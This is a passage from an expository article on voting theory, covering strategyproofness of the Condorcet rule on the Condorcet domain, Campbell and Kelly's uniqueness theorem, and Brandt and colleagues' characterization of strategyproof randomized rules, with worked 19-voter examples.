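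Borda elects the Condorcet winner less often than instant runoff on American ballots, although it does so more often in the spatial simulations. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, applied five versions of Borda to 419 elections with a Condorcet winner. The versions differ in the points they assign and in how they treat candidates whom a voter leaves unranked. They failed to elect the Condorcet winner in 2.6 to 5.5 percent of the elections. The version closest to ordinary Borda, which divides the unused points equally among the unranked candidates, failed in 3.1 percent.

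One reason for the difference is that many real elections have a clear favourite. In 228 of the 421 elections that Fox and Bruyns collected, a majority of voters ranked the same candidate first, so both Plurality and instant runoff were certain to elect the Condorcet winner. With many voters and three or more candidates, impartial culture almost never produces such a majority.

In the 2021 Democratic primary for Queens borough president, Borda fails to elect the Condorcet winner, while the other rules elect him. Donovan Richards had the most first-place votes and was the Condorcet winner, beating Elizabeth Crowley by 1,069 votes. But Crowley beat the third candidate, Jimmy Van Bramer, by 5,717 more votes than Richards did. This outweighed her loss to Richards, and all five versions of Borda elect her.

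There is less evidence on Plurality. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* reports an efficiency of 88 percent for both Plurality and Borda on its combined data, and 94 percent for instant runoff. Those data include sports results as well as votes, so they are a poor guide to political elections. On the rankings of cities, Plurality's efficiency is only 46 percent.

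The American ballots come from elections held under instant runoff, and people might vote differently under another rule. Fox and Bruyns found that under the 3.1 percent version of Borda, in 22.3 percent of their elections, a group of voters could have ranked fewer candidates and got a winner they preferred.

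## Why the Condorcet rule cannot be manipulated on the domain

Under the Condorcet rule, no voter or group of voters can gain by lying, provided that both the honest profile and the reported one have a Condorcet winner. The proof takes a few lines and works for any number of voters and alternatives.

### The proof

Suppose x is the Condorcet winner when everyone is honest, and a group of voters all prefer y to x. Since x beats y, more than half of all voters prefer x to y. None of them belongs to the group, so their ballots stay the same when the group lies. More than half of the reported ballots therefore still rank x above y, so y cannot be the Condorcet winner of the reported profile.

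The Condorcet rule is group-strategyproof on the domain, which means that no group can change the outcome to the benefit of all its members. Since rankings have no ties, any group that changes the winner has at least one member who ends up worse off. A group can be a single voter, so the rule is also strategyproof.

Campbell and Kelly call this result the folk theorem. Elkind and colleagues credit the version for groups to a 1991 book by Hervé Moulin. In *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2020) trace the result for single-peaked rankings to a 1961 paper by Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson.

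The 19-voter profile shows that the size of the majorities doesn't matter. There c beats a and b by 10 to 9 each, the smallest possible lead. The nine voters who prefer b to c already count for b against c, so they can't give b a tenth vote by misreporting. The same is true of the nine who prefer a to c. Only the ten voters who prefer c to b can make c lose to b. If one of the cba voters reports bca, for example, b beats c by 10 to 9 and becomes the Condorcet winner, which is worse for that voter.

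The proof uses the domain assumption twice. The honest profile must have a Condorcet winner, so that a majority prefers x to y. The reported profile must also have one, because otherwise y could win despite losing to x.

A single voter can exploit this in the 19-voter profile. Suppose one of the four bca voters reports bac. Then a beats c by 10 to 9, c still beats b by 10 to 9, and b still beats a by 12 to 7, so there is no Condorcet winner. Black's rule, which uses Borda scores in such cases, elects b with 21 points against 19 for c and 17 for a. The voter therefore gets their favourite, b, instead of their second choice, c.

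### Manipulating Plurality and Borda

Plurality and Borda are manipulable even when both profiles have a Condorcet winner. The table shows what happens in the 19-voter profile if one of the six cba voters lies. In this example, both rules break ties in favour of c, then b, then a.

| | All honest | One cba voter reports bca | One cba voter reports cab |
|---|---|---|---|
| First places (a, b, c) | 7, 6, 6 | 7, 7, 5 | 7, 6, 6 |
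| Borda scores (a, b, c) | 16, 21, 20 | 16, 22, 19 | 17, 20, 20 |
| Plurality winner | a | b | a |
| Borda winner | b | b | c |
| Condorcet winner | c | b | c |

Under Plurality, honest voting elects a, this voter's last choice. If the voter reports bca instead, b ties with a and wins the tie-break. Under the Condorcet rule, the same lie changes the winner from c, the voter's favourite, to b, their second choice.

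Under Borda, b wins if everyone votes honestly. The voter still ranks c first but moves b from second place to last, which takes a point from b and gives it to a. Now b and c tie, and c wins the tie-break.

Neither manipulation depends on the order for breaking ties. If a fair lottery breaks them, lying under Plurality changes the outcome from a for certain to an even chance of a or b, and lying under Borda changes it from b for certain to an even chance of b or c. Both changes are gains for the liar by stochastic dominance. Two cba voters acting together can manipulate either rule without a tie. If both report bca, b beats a under Plurality by 8 first places to 7. If both report cab, c wins under Borda with 20 points against 19 for b and 18 for a. These profiles also have Condorcet winners, b in the first case and c in the second.

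### Campbell and Kelly's theorem

In 2003 Campbell and Kelly proved that if the number of voters is odd and greater than 1 and there are at least three alternatives, the Condorcet rule is the only deterministic rule on the Condorcet domain that is strategyproof, non-imposing and not a dictatorship.

Dictatorships are also strategyproof and non-imposing, so exactly n + 1 deterministic rules on the domain have both properties. On the set of all profiles, only the n dictatorships have both, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

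Suppose there are five voters and a rule elects the Condorcet winner of a committee made up of voters 1, 2 and 3. The committee members can't gain by lying, for the same reason as before, and the other two voters have no influence. But the rule has no outcome at some profiles in the domain. If the committee's ballots are abc, bca and cab and the other two voters both report abc, then a is the Condorcet winner of the full electorate, but the committee has none. Campbell and Kelly's theorem implies that every way of choosing winners at such profiles lets some voter gain by lying at some profile.

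A second theorem in the same paper also rules out the dictatorships. It allows voters to have cyclic preferences. Campbell and Kelly justify this by citing laboratory experiments in which people showed such preferences. A voter who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a may have no favourite, so "elect voter 1's favourite" doesn't always give an outcome. On the enlarged domain of all profiles that have a Condorcet winner, with cyclic preferences allowed, the Condorcet rule is the only deterministic rule that is strategyproof and non-imposing.

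### How the uniqueness proof works

The proof of the main theorem starts with a strategyproof and non-imposing rule and shows in three steps that the rule is either a dictatorship or the Condorcet rule. Most of the steps replace ballots one at a time and use strategyproofness to limit how the winner can change. Strategyproofness on the domain applies only to profiles with a Condorcet winner, so each intermediate profile must have one.

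**Step 1: if everyone ranks x first, x wins.** By non-imposition, the rule elects x at some profile. Suppose the voters in that profile switch, one at a time, to ballots that rank x first. The winner remains x after each switch, because otherwise the voter who just switched, and now ranks x first, could gain by reporting their old ballot.

The order in which we replace the ballots matters. Suppose three voters report cab, bca and bca, and the rule elects a even though b is the Condorcet winner. We want to change every ballot to abc.

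| | Voter 1 changes first | Condorcet winner | Voter 2 changes first | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | cab, bca, bca | b | cab, bca, bca | b |
| One change | abc, bca, bca | b | cab, abc, bca | none |
| Two changes | abc, abc, bca | a | abc, abc, bca | a |
| Three changes | abc, abc, abc | a | abc, abc, abc | a |

If voter 2 goes first, the profile becomes the classic cycle. Campbell and Kelly avoid this by starting with the voters who already prefer a to b. Then b remains the Condorcet winner until more than half of the ballots rank a first, at which point a becomes the Condorcet winner. With an even number of voters, a and b would tie halfway. Lauren Merrill showed in *Parity dependence of a majority rule characterization on the Condorcet domain* (2011) that the theorem is false for even n.

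**Step 2.** If the rule is not a dictatorship, x wins whenever more than half of the voters rank x first. Suppose instead that the rule elects y at some profile where a majority ranks x first. Among all such profiles, choose one where this majority is as large as possible. Then any voter outside the majority could get x elected by ranking it first. None of them can gain by doing so, so they all prefer y to x.

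Campbell and Kelly next show that y still wins if the voters in the majority rank x first and y last, and the others rank y first and x second. As long as the majority keeps these ballots, x is the Condorcet winner whatever the other voters report, so they can submit any rankings without leaving the domain.

They can also get any alternative elected. We have already seen this for x and y. For any third alternative z, let them switch one at a time to ballots that rank z first and y second. If the winner ever changes from y, it must change to z, since otherwise the voter who has just switched would do better with their old ballot. Suppose instead that y wins throughout. Now let the members of the majority switch one at a time to ballots that rank z first. Every voter still ranks either x or z first, so for odd n one of the two always has a majority and the profile stays in the domain. The members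 of the majority ranked y last, so any change of winner would be a gain for the voter who switched. By strategyproofness, y therefore still wins when everyone ranks z first, which contradicts step 1.

With the majority's ballots fixed, the rule is therefore strategyproof and non-imposing for the remaining voters, and it is defined for every combination of their ballots. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, one of these voters is then a dictator. The proof must still show that this voter also decides the outcome when the majority's ballots change.

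The order of replacements matters again in this last part. Suppose the rule elects c when the ballots are abc, abc and cab, so voter 3 gets their favourite although the other two rank it last. We want to show that c also wins if voters 1 and 2 report bca. Changing one of their ballots directly from abc to bca produces the classic cycle, which has no Condorcet winner. Instead, both voters first switch to bac, and then both switch to bca. Every profile on this route has a Condorcet winner, first a and then b. The voter who switches always ranks c last just before the switch, so any change of winner would be a gain for that voter, and c has to remain the winner.

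**Step 3: every Condorcet winner wins.** Suppose a non-dictatorial rule sometimes fails to elect the Condorcet winner x, and choose a profile where this happens and x has as many first places as possible. Let y be the alternative the rule elects. By step 2, no more than half of the voters rank x first. But more than half prefer x to y, so some voter prefers x to y without ranking x first. If this voter moves x to the top of their ballot, x is still the Condorcet winner and has one more first place, so the rule elects x. The voter has gained by lying, which contradicts strategyproofness.

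The third step also suggests looking for manipulations in which a voter who prefers the Condorcet winner to the elected alternative ranks the Condorcet winner first. In the 19-voter profile with the same tie-breaking order, Plurality elects a. If a bca voter, who prefers c to a, reports cba, then c ties with a on 7 first places and wins the tie-break. Borda elects b. If an acb voter, who prefers c to b, reports cab, then c ties with b on 21 points and wins the tie-break.

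The published proof contained an error, which Campbell and Kelly repaired thirteen years later in *Correction to "A Strategy-proofness Characterization of Majority Rule"* (2016). They report that the theorem was correct as stated.

### Why choosing the leftmost favourite fails

Many more rules are strategyproof if all voters have single-peaked rankings for a fixed order of the alternatives on a line. One of them elects the leftmost alternative that any voter ranks first. A voter whose favourite wins has no reason to lie. Any other voter's favourite is to the right of the winner, and they can change the result only by claiming a favourite to the left of the winner, which elects an alternative they like less.

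In 1980 Moulin described all the rules on these profiles that are anonymous, strategyproof and never elect a Pareto-dominated alternative. As Elkind and colleagues explain, they are exactly the rules that add n − 1 fixed votes, often called phantom voters, to the n voters' favourites, line up all 2n − 1 from left to right, and elect the middle one.

With three voters and the order a, b, c, there are two phantom voters and six possible rules. The table shows whom each rule elects when the voters disagree about the two ends of the line.

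| Phantom votes | Favourites a, a, c | Favourites a, c, c |
|---|---|---|
| a, a (leftmost favourite) | a | a |
| a, b | a | b |
| a, c (median favourite) | a | c |
| b, b | b | b |
| b, c | b | c |
| c, c (rightmost favourite) | c | c |

Only the median rule elects the majority's favourite in both columns. All six are strategyproof when every ballot has to be single-peaked.

On the Condorcet domain, voters can manipulate the leftmost rule because their rankings need not be single-peaked. Campbell and Kelly give an example with three voters, in which voters 1 and 2 rank b first and voter 3 has the ranking cab. The leftmost favourite is b, which voter 3 likes least. If voter 3 reports abc instead, the leftmost favourite is a, which voter 3 prefers to b. Both profiles are in the domain, because two of the three voters rank b first and b is therefore the Condorcet winner. A voter with the single-peaked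 ranking cba would not gain from reporting abc, because they prefer b to a.

Electing the median favourite can also be manipulated, although it elects the Condorcet winner on single-peaked profiles. Suppose three voters have the rankings acb, bac and cab. Their favourites are a, b and c, so the median is b, but a beats both rivals by 2 to 1. Voter 3 prefers a to b, and can make a the median favourite by reporting abc. The Condorcet winner is a in both profiles. Of the two rules, only the Condorcet rule remains strategyproof on the larger domain.

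Campbell and Kelly conclude that Moulin's results are not robust to large expansions of the domain, even when every added profile has a Condorcet winner. A defender of the leftmost rule could answer that it only needs to work in the setting for which it was designed. If a council is choosing a tax rate and everyone's preferences are single-peaked, the theorem on the larger domain gives no reason to drop the rule.

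### Voters cannot tell which lies stay in the domain

A voter who doesn't know the other ballots can't tell whether a lie would keep the profile in the domain. Campbell and Kelly accept that this limits how widely their results apply. But they reply that single-peaked domains have a similar drawback, since a voter has to know the order of the alternatives on the line to tell which ballots are admissible.

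The comparison is limited, because an organiser can announce the order in advance and design the ballot to fit it. Dasgupta and Maskin describe a community choosing how much of a public good to provide. Each citizen names an amount, the community provides the median amount, and everyone pays an equal share of the cost. Citizens can lie about the amount they want, but they cannot report a ranking that isn't single-peaked. No ballot paper could enforce the Condorcet domain in this way, because every ranking is admissible alongside some combination of other ballots. Dasgupta and Maskin also think it unrealistic to assume that voters in a presidential election would lie only within a restricted domain.

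Another reply, suggested by Campbell and Kelly (2016) in *A Strategy-Proofness Characterization of Plurality Rule*, is to define the rule on all profiles but require it to be strategyproof only on an important part of them. Voters can then report any ranking and don't need to know where the domain ends. But the guarantee doesn't cover the bca voter who creates a cycle under Black's rule.

Dasgupta and Maskin try to cover such lies too. Their rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise usually draws at random from the Smith set, the smallest set of alternatives that all beat every alternative outside it. They assume a very large electorate whose true rankings come from a cycle-free set, and prove that no coalition can gain even if its members can report any rankings.

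Whether the rule can be manipulated depends on what counts as a gain. Under Dasgupta and Maskin's definition, a coalition gains only if none of its members risks an outcome worse than the winner under honest voting. In the 19-voter profile, the bca voter gets c for certain by voting honestly, while reporting bac creates a cycle in which the rule draws a, b or c with probability 1/3 each. This is not a gain by their definition, because a, which the voter ranks last, might win. But if the voter values b at 1, a at 0 and c at u, the lottery is worth (1 + u)/3, which is more than u whenever u is below 1/2. A voter who strongly prefers b to c would therefore lie, so the rule is not strategyproof in the stochastic dominance sense. Their theorem rules out lies by voters who won't risk a worse outcome, but voters are not known to be this cautious.

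### Does the domain favour the Condorcet rule?

It may seem unsurprising that a domain defined by Condorcet winners singles out the rule that elects them. Campbell and Kelly themselves say they are "loading the dice".

The choice of domain guarantees that the Condorcet rule always has an outcome and is strategyproof, but not that other rules are manipulable. Plurality, Borda and the leftmost rule also have an outcome at every profile in the domain, and we need the theorem to conclude that each of them is manipulable. For odd n, every single-peaked profile also has a Condorcet winner, yet many rules are strategyproof on those profiles.

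But a different domain can single out a different rule in the same way. In their 2016 paper on Plurality, Campbell and Kelly consider the profiles in which one alternative has more first places than any other. With at least four voters and four alternatives, Plurality is the only deterministic rule on this domain that is strategyproof, non-imposing and non-dictatorial.

Plurality is strategyproof there. Suppose x has the most first places and a voter prefers y to x. This voter doesn't rank x first, so they can't reduce x's total, and they can add at most one first place to y's. Since y was at least one behind, the best they can do is create a tie, which takes the profile out of the domain. The lie that made b the Plurality winner in the 19-voter profile produced such a tie, at 7 first places each.

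So Campbell and Kelly's 2003 theorem can't show on its own that the Condorcet rule is better than Plurality. That conclusion also requires a separate reason to care about profiles with a Condorcet winner, such as the argument from majority rule. The size of the domain isn't such a reason, because ties for the most first places are rare in large electorates, so Plurality's domain contains almost every profile and is larger than the Condorcet domain.

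On the Condorcet domain, no group of any size can gain by misreporting preferences under the Condorcet rule if the resulting profile also has a Condorcet winner. Under Plurality, two voters can gain together even when both the original and resulting profiles have a unique Plurality winner. In the 19-voter profile, a leads with 7 first places, but if two cba voters report bca, b wins with 8. Both voters prefer b to a.

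## Which randomized rules are strategyproof on the domain

When the number of voters n is odd, the dictatorships and the Condorcet rule are the only deterministic rules on the Condorcet domain that are strategyproof and non-imposing. An SDS that picks one of these rules at random is a mixture of them and is also strategyproof. Brandt and colleagues proved in 2023 that, for odd n, these mixtures are the only strategyproof and non-imposing SDSs on the domain.

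### Lotteries and unknown utilities

Strategyproofness compares lotteries by stochastic dominance, so it protects voters whatever their utilities. To see why, take a voter with the ranking abc, whose utilities satisfy u(a) > u(b) > u(c). The expected utility of a lottery p is

u(c) + [u(b) − u(c)] × p(a or b) + [u(a) − u(b)] × p(a).

Both brackets are positive, but their sizes differ from voter to voter. If p gives at least as high a probability as q to a, and also to "a or b", then p is at least as good as q for every abc voter. If q gives a higher probability to either of these, some abc voter prefers q, because either bracket can be as large as we like compared with the other.

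Whether a voter gains by misreporting can depend on the voter's utilities. Suppose three voters have the rankings abc, bca and cba, and Plurality breaks ties with a fair lottery. If all three report truthfully, each alternative wins with probability 1/3. If the abc voter reports bac instead, b has two first places and wins for certain. Both profiles are in the domain, since b is the Condorcet winner in each. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) compares the same two lotteries for three sets of utilities.

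| Utilities of a, b, c | Honest ballot (1/3 each) | False ballot (b for certain) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 4/3 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 0 | 5/3 | 2 |

The voter gains from lying exactly when u(b) is above the midpoint between u(a) and u(c). Honesty gives a higher probability of a (1/3 instead of 0) but a lower probability of "a or b" (2/3 instead of 1), so neither lottery stochastically dominates the other. Plurality therefore isn't strategyproof, even though many abc voters would have no reason to lie.

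Strategyproofness based on stochastic dominance is demanding, and Lederer also studies a weaker standard, which requires only that voters whose utilities belong to a chosen set cannot gain by misreporting. One rule in the paper elects any alternative that a majority ranks first, and otherwise draws at random from the alternatives that have at least one first place. With three voters, this is Plurality with a random tie-break. With three alternatives, it is strategyproof for voters whose utility drops at least as much from first choice to second as from second to third. Someone confident that voters feel strongly about their favourites can therefore accept rules that the theorems about stochastic dominance exclude.

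### Gibbard's random dictatorship theorem

The random dictatorship theorem of 1977 is the benchmark for randomized rules. With at least three alternatives, an SDS defined on all profiles is strategyproof and non-imposing if and only if it is a random dictatorship. Gibbard stated the theorem with ex post efficiency in place of non-imposition and credited that version to Hugo Sonnenschein.

The theorem follows from a broader result in the same paper, that every strategyproof SDS on all profiles is a mixture of strategyproof rules, each either unilateral or duple. A unilateral rule uses only one voter's ballot, and a duple rule always elects one of two fixed alternatives.

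If a mixture elects x with probability 1 at some profile, so does every rule in the mixture. A duple rule never elects a third alternative, so a non-imposing mixture contains no duple rules. Under each unilateral rule in it, one voter can make any alternative win for certain by casting a suitable ballot. Such a rule is strategyproof only if that voter's honest ballot always elects their favourite, which makes the rule a dictatorship.

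Gibbard judged all mixtures of unilateral and duple rules "grossly defective" as ways of making collective decisions. In a later version of their 2022 paper, however, Brandt and colleagues call the random dictatorship theorem much more positive than the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because the uniform random dictatorship, unlike an ordinary dictatorship, treats all voters alike.

### The mixtures on the Condorcet domain

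On the Condorcet domain, one more rule enters the mixture. Suppose n is odd, with at least three voters and three alternatives. The strategyproof and non-imposing SDSs on the domain are then exactly those that average the n dictatorships and the Condorcet rule with fixed weights. Such a rule gives the Condorcet winner the probability

w + (total weight of the voters who rank it first),

and gives any other alternative the total weight of the voters who rank that alternative first. Here w is the weight of the Condorcet rule. All the weights are non-negative, sum to 1 and stay the same at every profile.

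These mixtures are strategyproof and unanimous. If a voter with some utilities could gain by lying under a mixture, the same lie would also benefit that voter under at least one of the rules in it, but all of those rules are strategyproof. If every voter ranks x first, every rule in the mixture elects x, so the mixture does too.

For example, a mixture can put weight 1/2 on the Condorcet rule and 1/2 on the uniform random dictatorship, so that each of 19 voters has weight 1/38. In the 19-voter profile, 7 voters rank a first, 6 rank b first and 6 rank c first, and c is the Condorcet winner. The mixture therefore elects a with probability 7/38, b with probability 6/38 and c with probability 6/38 + 19/38 = 25/38.

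The next table applies three lies that paid under Plurality or Borda in the previous section.

| Ballots | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 7/38 | 6/38 | 25/38 |
| One cba voter reports bca | 7/38 | 26/38 | 5/38 |
| One bca voter reports cba | 7/38 | 5/38 | 26/38 |
| One acb voter reports cab | 6/38 | 6/38 | 26/38 |

Each lie moves probability from the voter's favourite to their second choice and does not change the probability of their last choice, so the voter is worse off whatever their utilities are. The first lie hurts the voter most because it also changes the Condorcet winner.

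### One swap at a time

The hard part is to show that no other rule qualifies. The proof uses two properties of how a rule responds when a voter swaps two neighbouring alternatives on their ballot. A rule is localized if the swap leaves the probability of every other alternative unchanged. It is non-perverse if the swap never lowers the probability of the alternative that moves up.

Every strategyproof rule has both properties, on any domain. Suppose a voter changes their ballot from abcd to acbd, and both profiles are in the domain. A voter whose true ranking is one of these must not be able to raise the probability of a by reporting the other, so a has the same probability in both profiles. The same argument applies to the combined probability of a, b and c, so d's probability is also unchanged. Only the probabilities of b and c can change, and their sum stays the same. If c's probability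 fell when c moved up, b's would rise by the same amount, and a voter whose true ranking is abcd would gain by reporting acbd.

Plurality is not localized. In the three-voter example, when the abc voter swaps a and b, the probability of c falls from 1/3 to 0.

Gibbard proved that the converse also holds on the set of all profiles, so a rule there is strategyproof exactly when it is localized and non-perverse. Any lie breaks down into swaps that each move an alternative above a neighbour the voter likes better, and no such swap can help the voter. On the Condorcet domain, this argument can fail because a profile between two swaps may lie outside the domain. For example, if the other two voters report bca and cab, the shortest route from acb to bac goes through abc, which creates a Condorcet cycle. Brandt and colleagues avoid this problem by using only the direction that holds on every domain,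 namely that a strategyproof rule is localized and non-perverse.

### Connectedness

Localizedness is most useful over a long series of swaps. If a path of swaps leads from one profile to another without leaving the domain or moving x, then x has the same probability in both profiles. Such a path can exist only if x keeps its position, meaning that every voter ranks the same alternatives above x in both profiles.

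The order of the swaps can matter. Suppose we go from the profile bac, bca, cab to the profile abc, bca, cba without moving c. Voters 1 and 3 each have to swap a and b. If voter 1 goes first, the result is a Condorcet cycle. If voter 3 goes first, the profile becomes bac, bca, cba, in which b is the Condorcet winner, and voter 1 can then swap without leaving the domain.

Brandt and colleagues show that a safe path always exists for odd n. Suppose the Condorcet winner is y at the start and a different alternative, z, at the end. Neither can be x, because x's pairwise results don't change while it keeps its position.

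1. Voters who prefer y to x move y to the top of their ballots, and the others move it up to just below x.
2. They do the same with z, placing it behind y wherever the two are on the same side of x. They also put the remaining alternatives in their final order, without moving any of them past x.
3. Voters who have y and z on the same side of x swap the two, one voter at a time.
4. The voters move y and then z down to their final places.

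During the third step, y and z each beat every other alternative, because at least as many voters rank them above it as in the profile where they were the Condorcet winner. With an odd number of voters, y and z can't tie, so one of them is the Condorcet winner after every swap. If the same alternative wins at both ends, the path is simpler, because that alternative can remain the Condorcet winner throughout.

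A domain with such paths is connected. So for odd n, a strategyproof rule on the Condorcet domain must give x the same probability in any two profiles where x has the same position on every ballot.

### Ex post efficiency

A strategyproof and non-imposing rule never elects a Pareto-dominated alternative. Suppose instead that every voter prefers x to y, but y wins with positive probability. If all voters move x to the top of their ballots, y keeps its position because x was already above it, so y also keeps its probability. Then x wins with probability less than 1 although everyone ranks it first.

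By non-imposition, however, x wins with probability 1 at some other profile in the domain. If x is the Condorcet winner there, the voters can move x to the top of every ballot. It remains the Condorcet winner throughout, and by non-perversity it still wins with probability 1.

If x is not the Condorcet winner, some alternative z beats it, because n is odd and there are no ties. Let the majority who prefer z to x move z to the top of their ballots, which makes z the Condorcet winner and leaves x in place. Next, let x rise to second place on their ballots and to first place on everyone else's. Finally, let the majority swap x and z one voter at a time. Every ballot has x or z on top, so one of them always has more than half of the first places and the profile stays in the domain. In the end everyone ranks x first, and x still has probability 1, since it never moved down.

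Both arguments end at a profile where every voter ranks x first. Connectedness requires x to have the same probability in all such profiles, but x's probability is below 1 in one of these two profiles and equal to 1 in the other. This contradiction proves that the rule is ex post efficient.

### Finding the weights

The next step is to show that the rule is a weighted combination of dictatorships and the Condorcet rule on the profiles in which a is the Condorcet winner.

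Suppose (n + 1)/2 voters rank a first and their ballots are fixed. Alternative a is the Condorcet winner whatever the other voters report, so they can submit any combination of ballots without leaving the domain. Let q be the probability of a when all the other voters rank it last. By non-perversity, q is the lowest probability a can have. If the other voters all rank b first and a last, b gets the remaining 1 − q. This follows from ex post efficiency when the majority ranks b second, and localizedness extends it to other orders.

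If q is 1, a always wins. Otherwise, subtracting q from a's probability and then dividing every probability by 1 − q gives a strategyproof and non-imposing rule for the remaining voters, defined for all their possible ballots. By Gibbard's theorem, this rule is a random dictatorship.

For example, with five voters, a mixture might give the Condorcet rule weight 1/2 and each voter weight 1/10. If voters 1, 2 and 3 rank a first, a's probability is at least 1/2 + 3/10 = 8/10. Voters 4 and 5 control the remaining 2/10, with 1/10 each. So far, the argument determines the weights of voters 4 and 5, but not how the 8/10 divides between the Condorcet rule and the other three voters.

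The same argument gives the missing weights for voters 1 and 2 when voters 3, 4 and 5 are the majority that ranks a first. A voter's weight doesn't depend on which majority is used, because voter i's weight is the probability of some other alternative when voter i ranks it first and everyone else ranks a first. The weight of the Condorcet rule is 1 minus the sum of the voters' weights. At this point in the proof, it could still be negative.

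The last case is a Condorcet winner that lacks a majority of first places, such as c in the 19-voter profile.

- Ten voters prefer c to a. If they all move c to the top, c has a majority of first places and a hasn't moved. So the probability of a is the same as before, and it equals the total weight of the seven voters who rank a first.
- Ten voters, not all the same ones, prefer c to b. If they move c to the top instead, the same argument shows that the probability of b equals the total weight of the six voters who rank b first.

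Alternative c gets the remaining probability, which is the weight of its six supporters plus the weight of the Condorcet rule. The same reasoning works for any number of alternatives.

### The same weights for every Condorcet winner

A strategyproof rule must also use the same weights when a is the Condorcet winner as when b is. Let voter i report cab and everyone else report abc. Then a is the Condorcet winner, and the probability of c is voter i's weight when a is the Condorcet winner. If everyone else reports bac instead, b becomes the Condorcet winner, and the probability of c is voter i's weight when b is the Condorcet winner. Since c stays in the same position on every ballot, its probability can't change, so the two weights are equal. This holds for every voter and every pair of alternatives, so the weight of the Condorcet rule is also the same whichever alternative is the Condorcet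 winner.

The last step is to show that the weight of the Condorcet rule is not negative. Suppose that nine of 19 voters report abc, nine report bac and one reports cba. Alternative b is the Condorcet winner, and a's probability is the total weight of the nine abc voters. If the cba voter switches to cab, a beats b 10 to 9 and becomes the Condorcet winner, which adds the weight of the Condorcet rule to a's probability. Moving a up can't reduce its probability, so this weight is at least zero. The argument requires that a single voter can replace one Condorcet winner with another, which is impossible when n is even.

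Campbell and Kelly's deterministic theorem follows. A mixture that gives positive weight to two different rules has a random outcome wherever those rules disagree, so a deterministic rule must give all the weight to one voter or to the Condorcet rule.

### Why the proportional rules fall outside the theorem

Proportional Borda and proportional Copeland are strategyproof but are not mixtures of this kind. Both rules draw two alternatives at random, independently of the ballots. Whichever pair is drawn, a voter cannot do better than to rank the two honestly.

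The theorem doesn't apply because both rules violate non-imposition. Each alternative is in the draw with probability 2/m, so it can't win more often than that, even if all voters rank it first. With ten alternatives, a unanimous favourite loses 80 percent of the time.

These two rules belong to a much larger class. Brandt and colleagues restate a 1979 theorem by Barberà that describes every anonymous, neutral and strategyproof SDS on the set of all profiles. Each is a mixture of two types of rule:

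- Under a point voting rule, each voter distributes a probability of 1/n among the positions on their ballot, and a higher position never gets less than a lower one. The uniform random dictatorship gives it all to first place.
- A supporting size rule draws two alternatives at random and chooses between them with odds that depend on how many voters prefer each. More support never hurts an alternative.

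Proportional Copeland is a supporting size rule, and proportional Borda belongs to both types. Another supporting size rule elects an alternative from the drawn pair if at least two thirds of the voters prefer it to the other, and otherwise tosses a coin. In the 19-voter profile, no alternative has the 13 votes it would need in any pair, so each wins with probability 1/3.

All of these rules and their mixtures with the Condorcet rule are strategyproof on the Condorcet domain. For example, the mixture that gives weight 1/2 each to proportional Copeland and the Condorcet rule elects b with probability 1/6 and c with probability 5/6 in the 19-voter profile. The theorem therefore lists all the strategyproof rules only if we require non-imposition. That requirement is mild, since it is hard to defend a rule that may reject an alternative everyone ranks first.

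### Groups of voters

Most of the mixtures are not strategyproof when groups of voters can misreport together. An SDS is group-strategyproof if, whenever a group misreports, at least one member finds the honest lottery at least as good by stochastic dominance. A group can therefore manipulate if every member would gain under some utilities consistent with their preferences.

With at least three voters, whether n is odd or even, the only group-strategyproof and non-imposing SDSs on the Condorcet domain are the dictatorships and the Condorcet rule. Brandt and colleagues rule out all the other mixtures with one example, in which voter i has the ranking cab and all the others have bac. If voter i's weight is positive but less than 1, the rule elects c with that probability and b otherwise. If everyone reports abc instead, a is certain to win.

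Everyone ranks alternative a second, so the lie replaces a gamble between each voter's best and worst alternatives with a sure compromise. Suppose each voter has utility 1 for their favourite and 0 for their last choice. Voter i gains if their utility for a exceeds their own weight, and each other voter gains if their utility for a exceeds 1 minus that weight. Gibbard used utilities of this form in 1977 to show that, on all profiles, a strategyproof SDS must be a dictatorship if it never produces a lottery that all voters would exchange for another.

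Under the half-and-half mixture with 19 voters, voter i has weight 1/38, so the other 18 voters would gain only if their utility for a were above 37/38, almost as high as for their favourite. A more even split requires less extreme utilities. Suppose nine voters have the ranking cab and ten have bac. The mixture elects c with probability 9/38 and b with probability 29/38. If all 19 report abc, the first group gains if its members' utility for a is above 9/38, and the second if theirs is above 29/38. Under the uniform random dictatorship, the thresholds are 9/19 and 10/19, so everyone gains if they all have a utility for a above 10/19, which is only slightly above the midpoint between their best and worst alternatives.

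These manipulations come from voters with different favourites who agree on a compromise and can trust each other to vote for it. A group whose members all have the same ranking can never gain under a mixture of dictatorships and the Condorcet rule, because lying would not get them a better result under any rule in the mixture.

### What chance adds on the domain

A strategyproof and non-imposing rule on the set of all profiles must be randomized to treat all voters alike. Fairness does not require randomization on the Condorcet domain, because the Condorcet rule already treats all voters and all alternatives alike.

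Every strategyproof and non-imposing SDS on the domain picks one of the same n + 1 deterministic rules at random, with probabilities that don't depend on the votes. Brandt and colleagues point out that on many other important domains, too, strategyproof randomized rules are mixtures of deterministic strategyproof ones, but this isn't true in every setting. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) studies rules whose outcome is a randomly drawn set of alternatives. With exactly three alternatives, some strategyproof rules of this kind are not mixtures of deterministic strategyproof rules that respect unanimous favourites.

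If we also require anonymity, all voters must have the same weight, so the only choice left is the weight w of the Condorcet rule. The table shows how w affects the outcome for the 19-voter profile.

| Weight w of the Condorcet rule | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform random dictatorship) | 7/19 | 6/19 | 6/19 |
| 1/20 | 7/20 | 6/20 | 7/20 |
| 1/2 | 7/38 | 6/38 | 25/38 |
| 1 (Condorcet rule) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

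Any weight above 1/20 makes the Condorcet winner c the most likely outcome. In general, the mixture guarantees a Condorcet winner a probability of at least w, and w can be as high as 1. However, Brandt and colleagues proved in 2022 that on the set of all profiles, no strategyproof SDS can guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability above 2/m.

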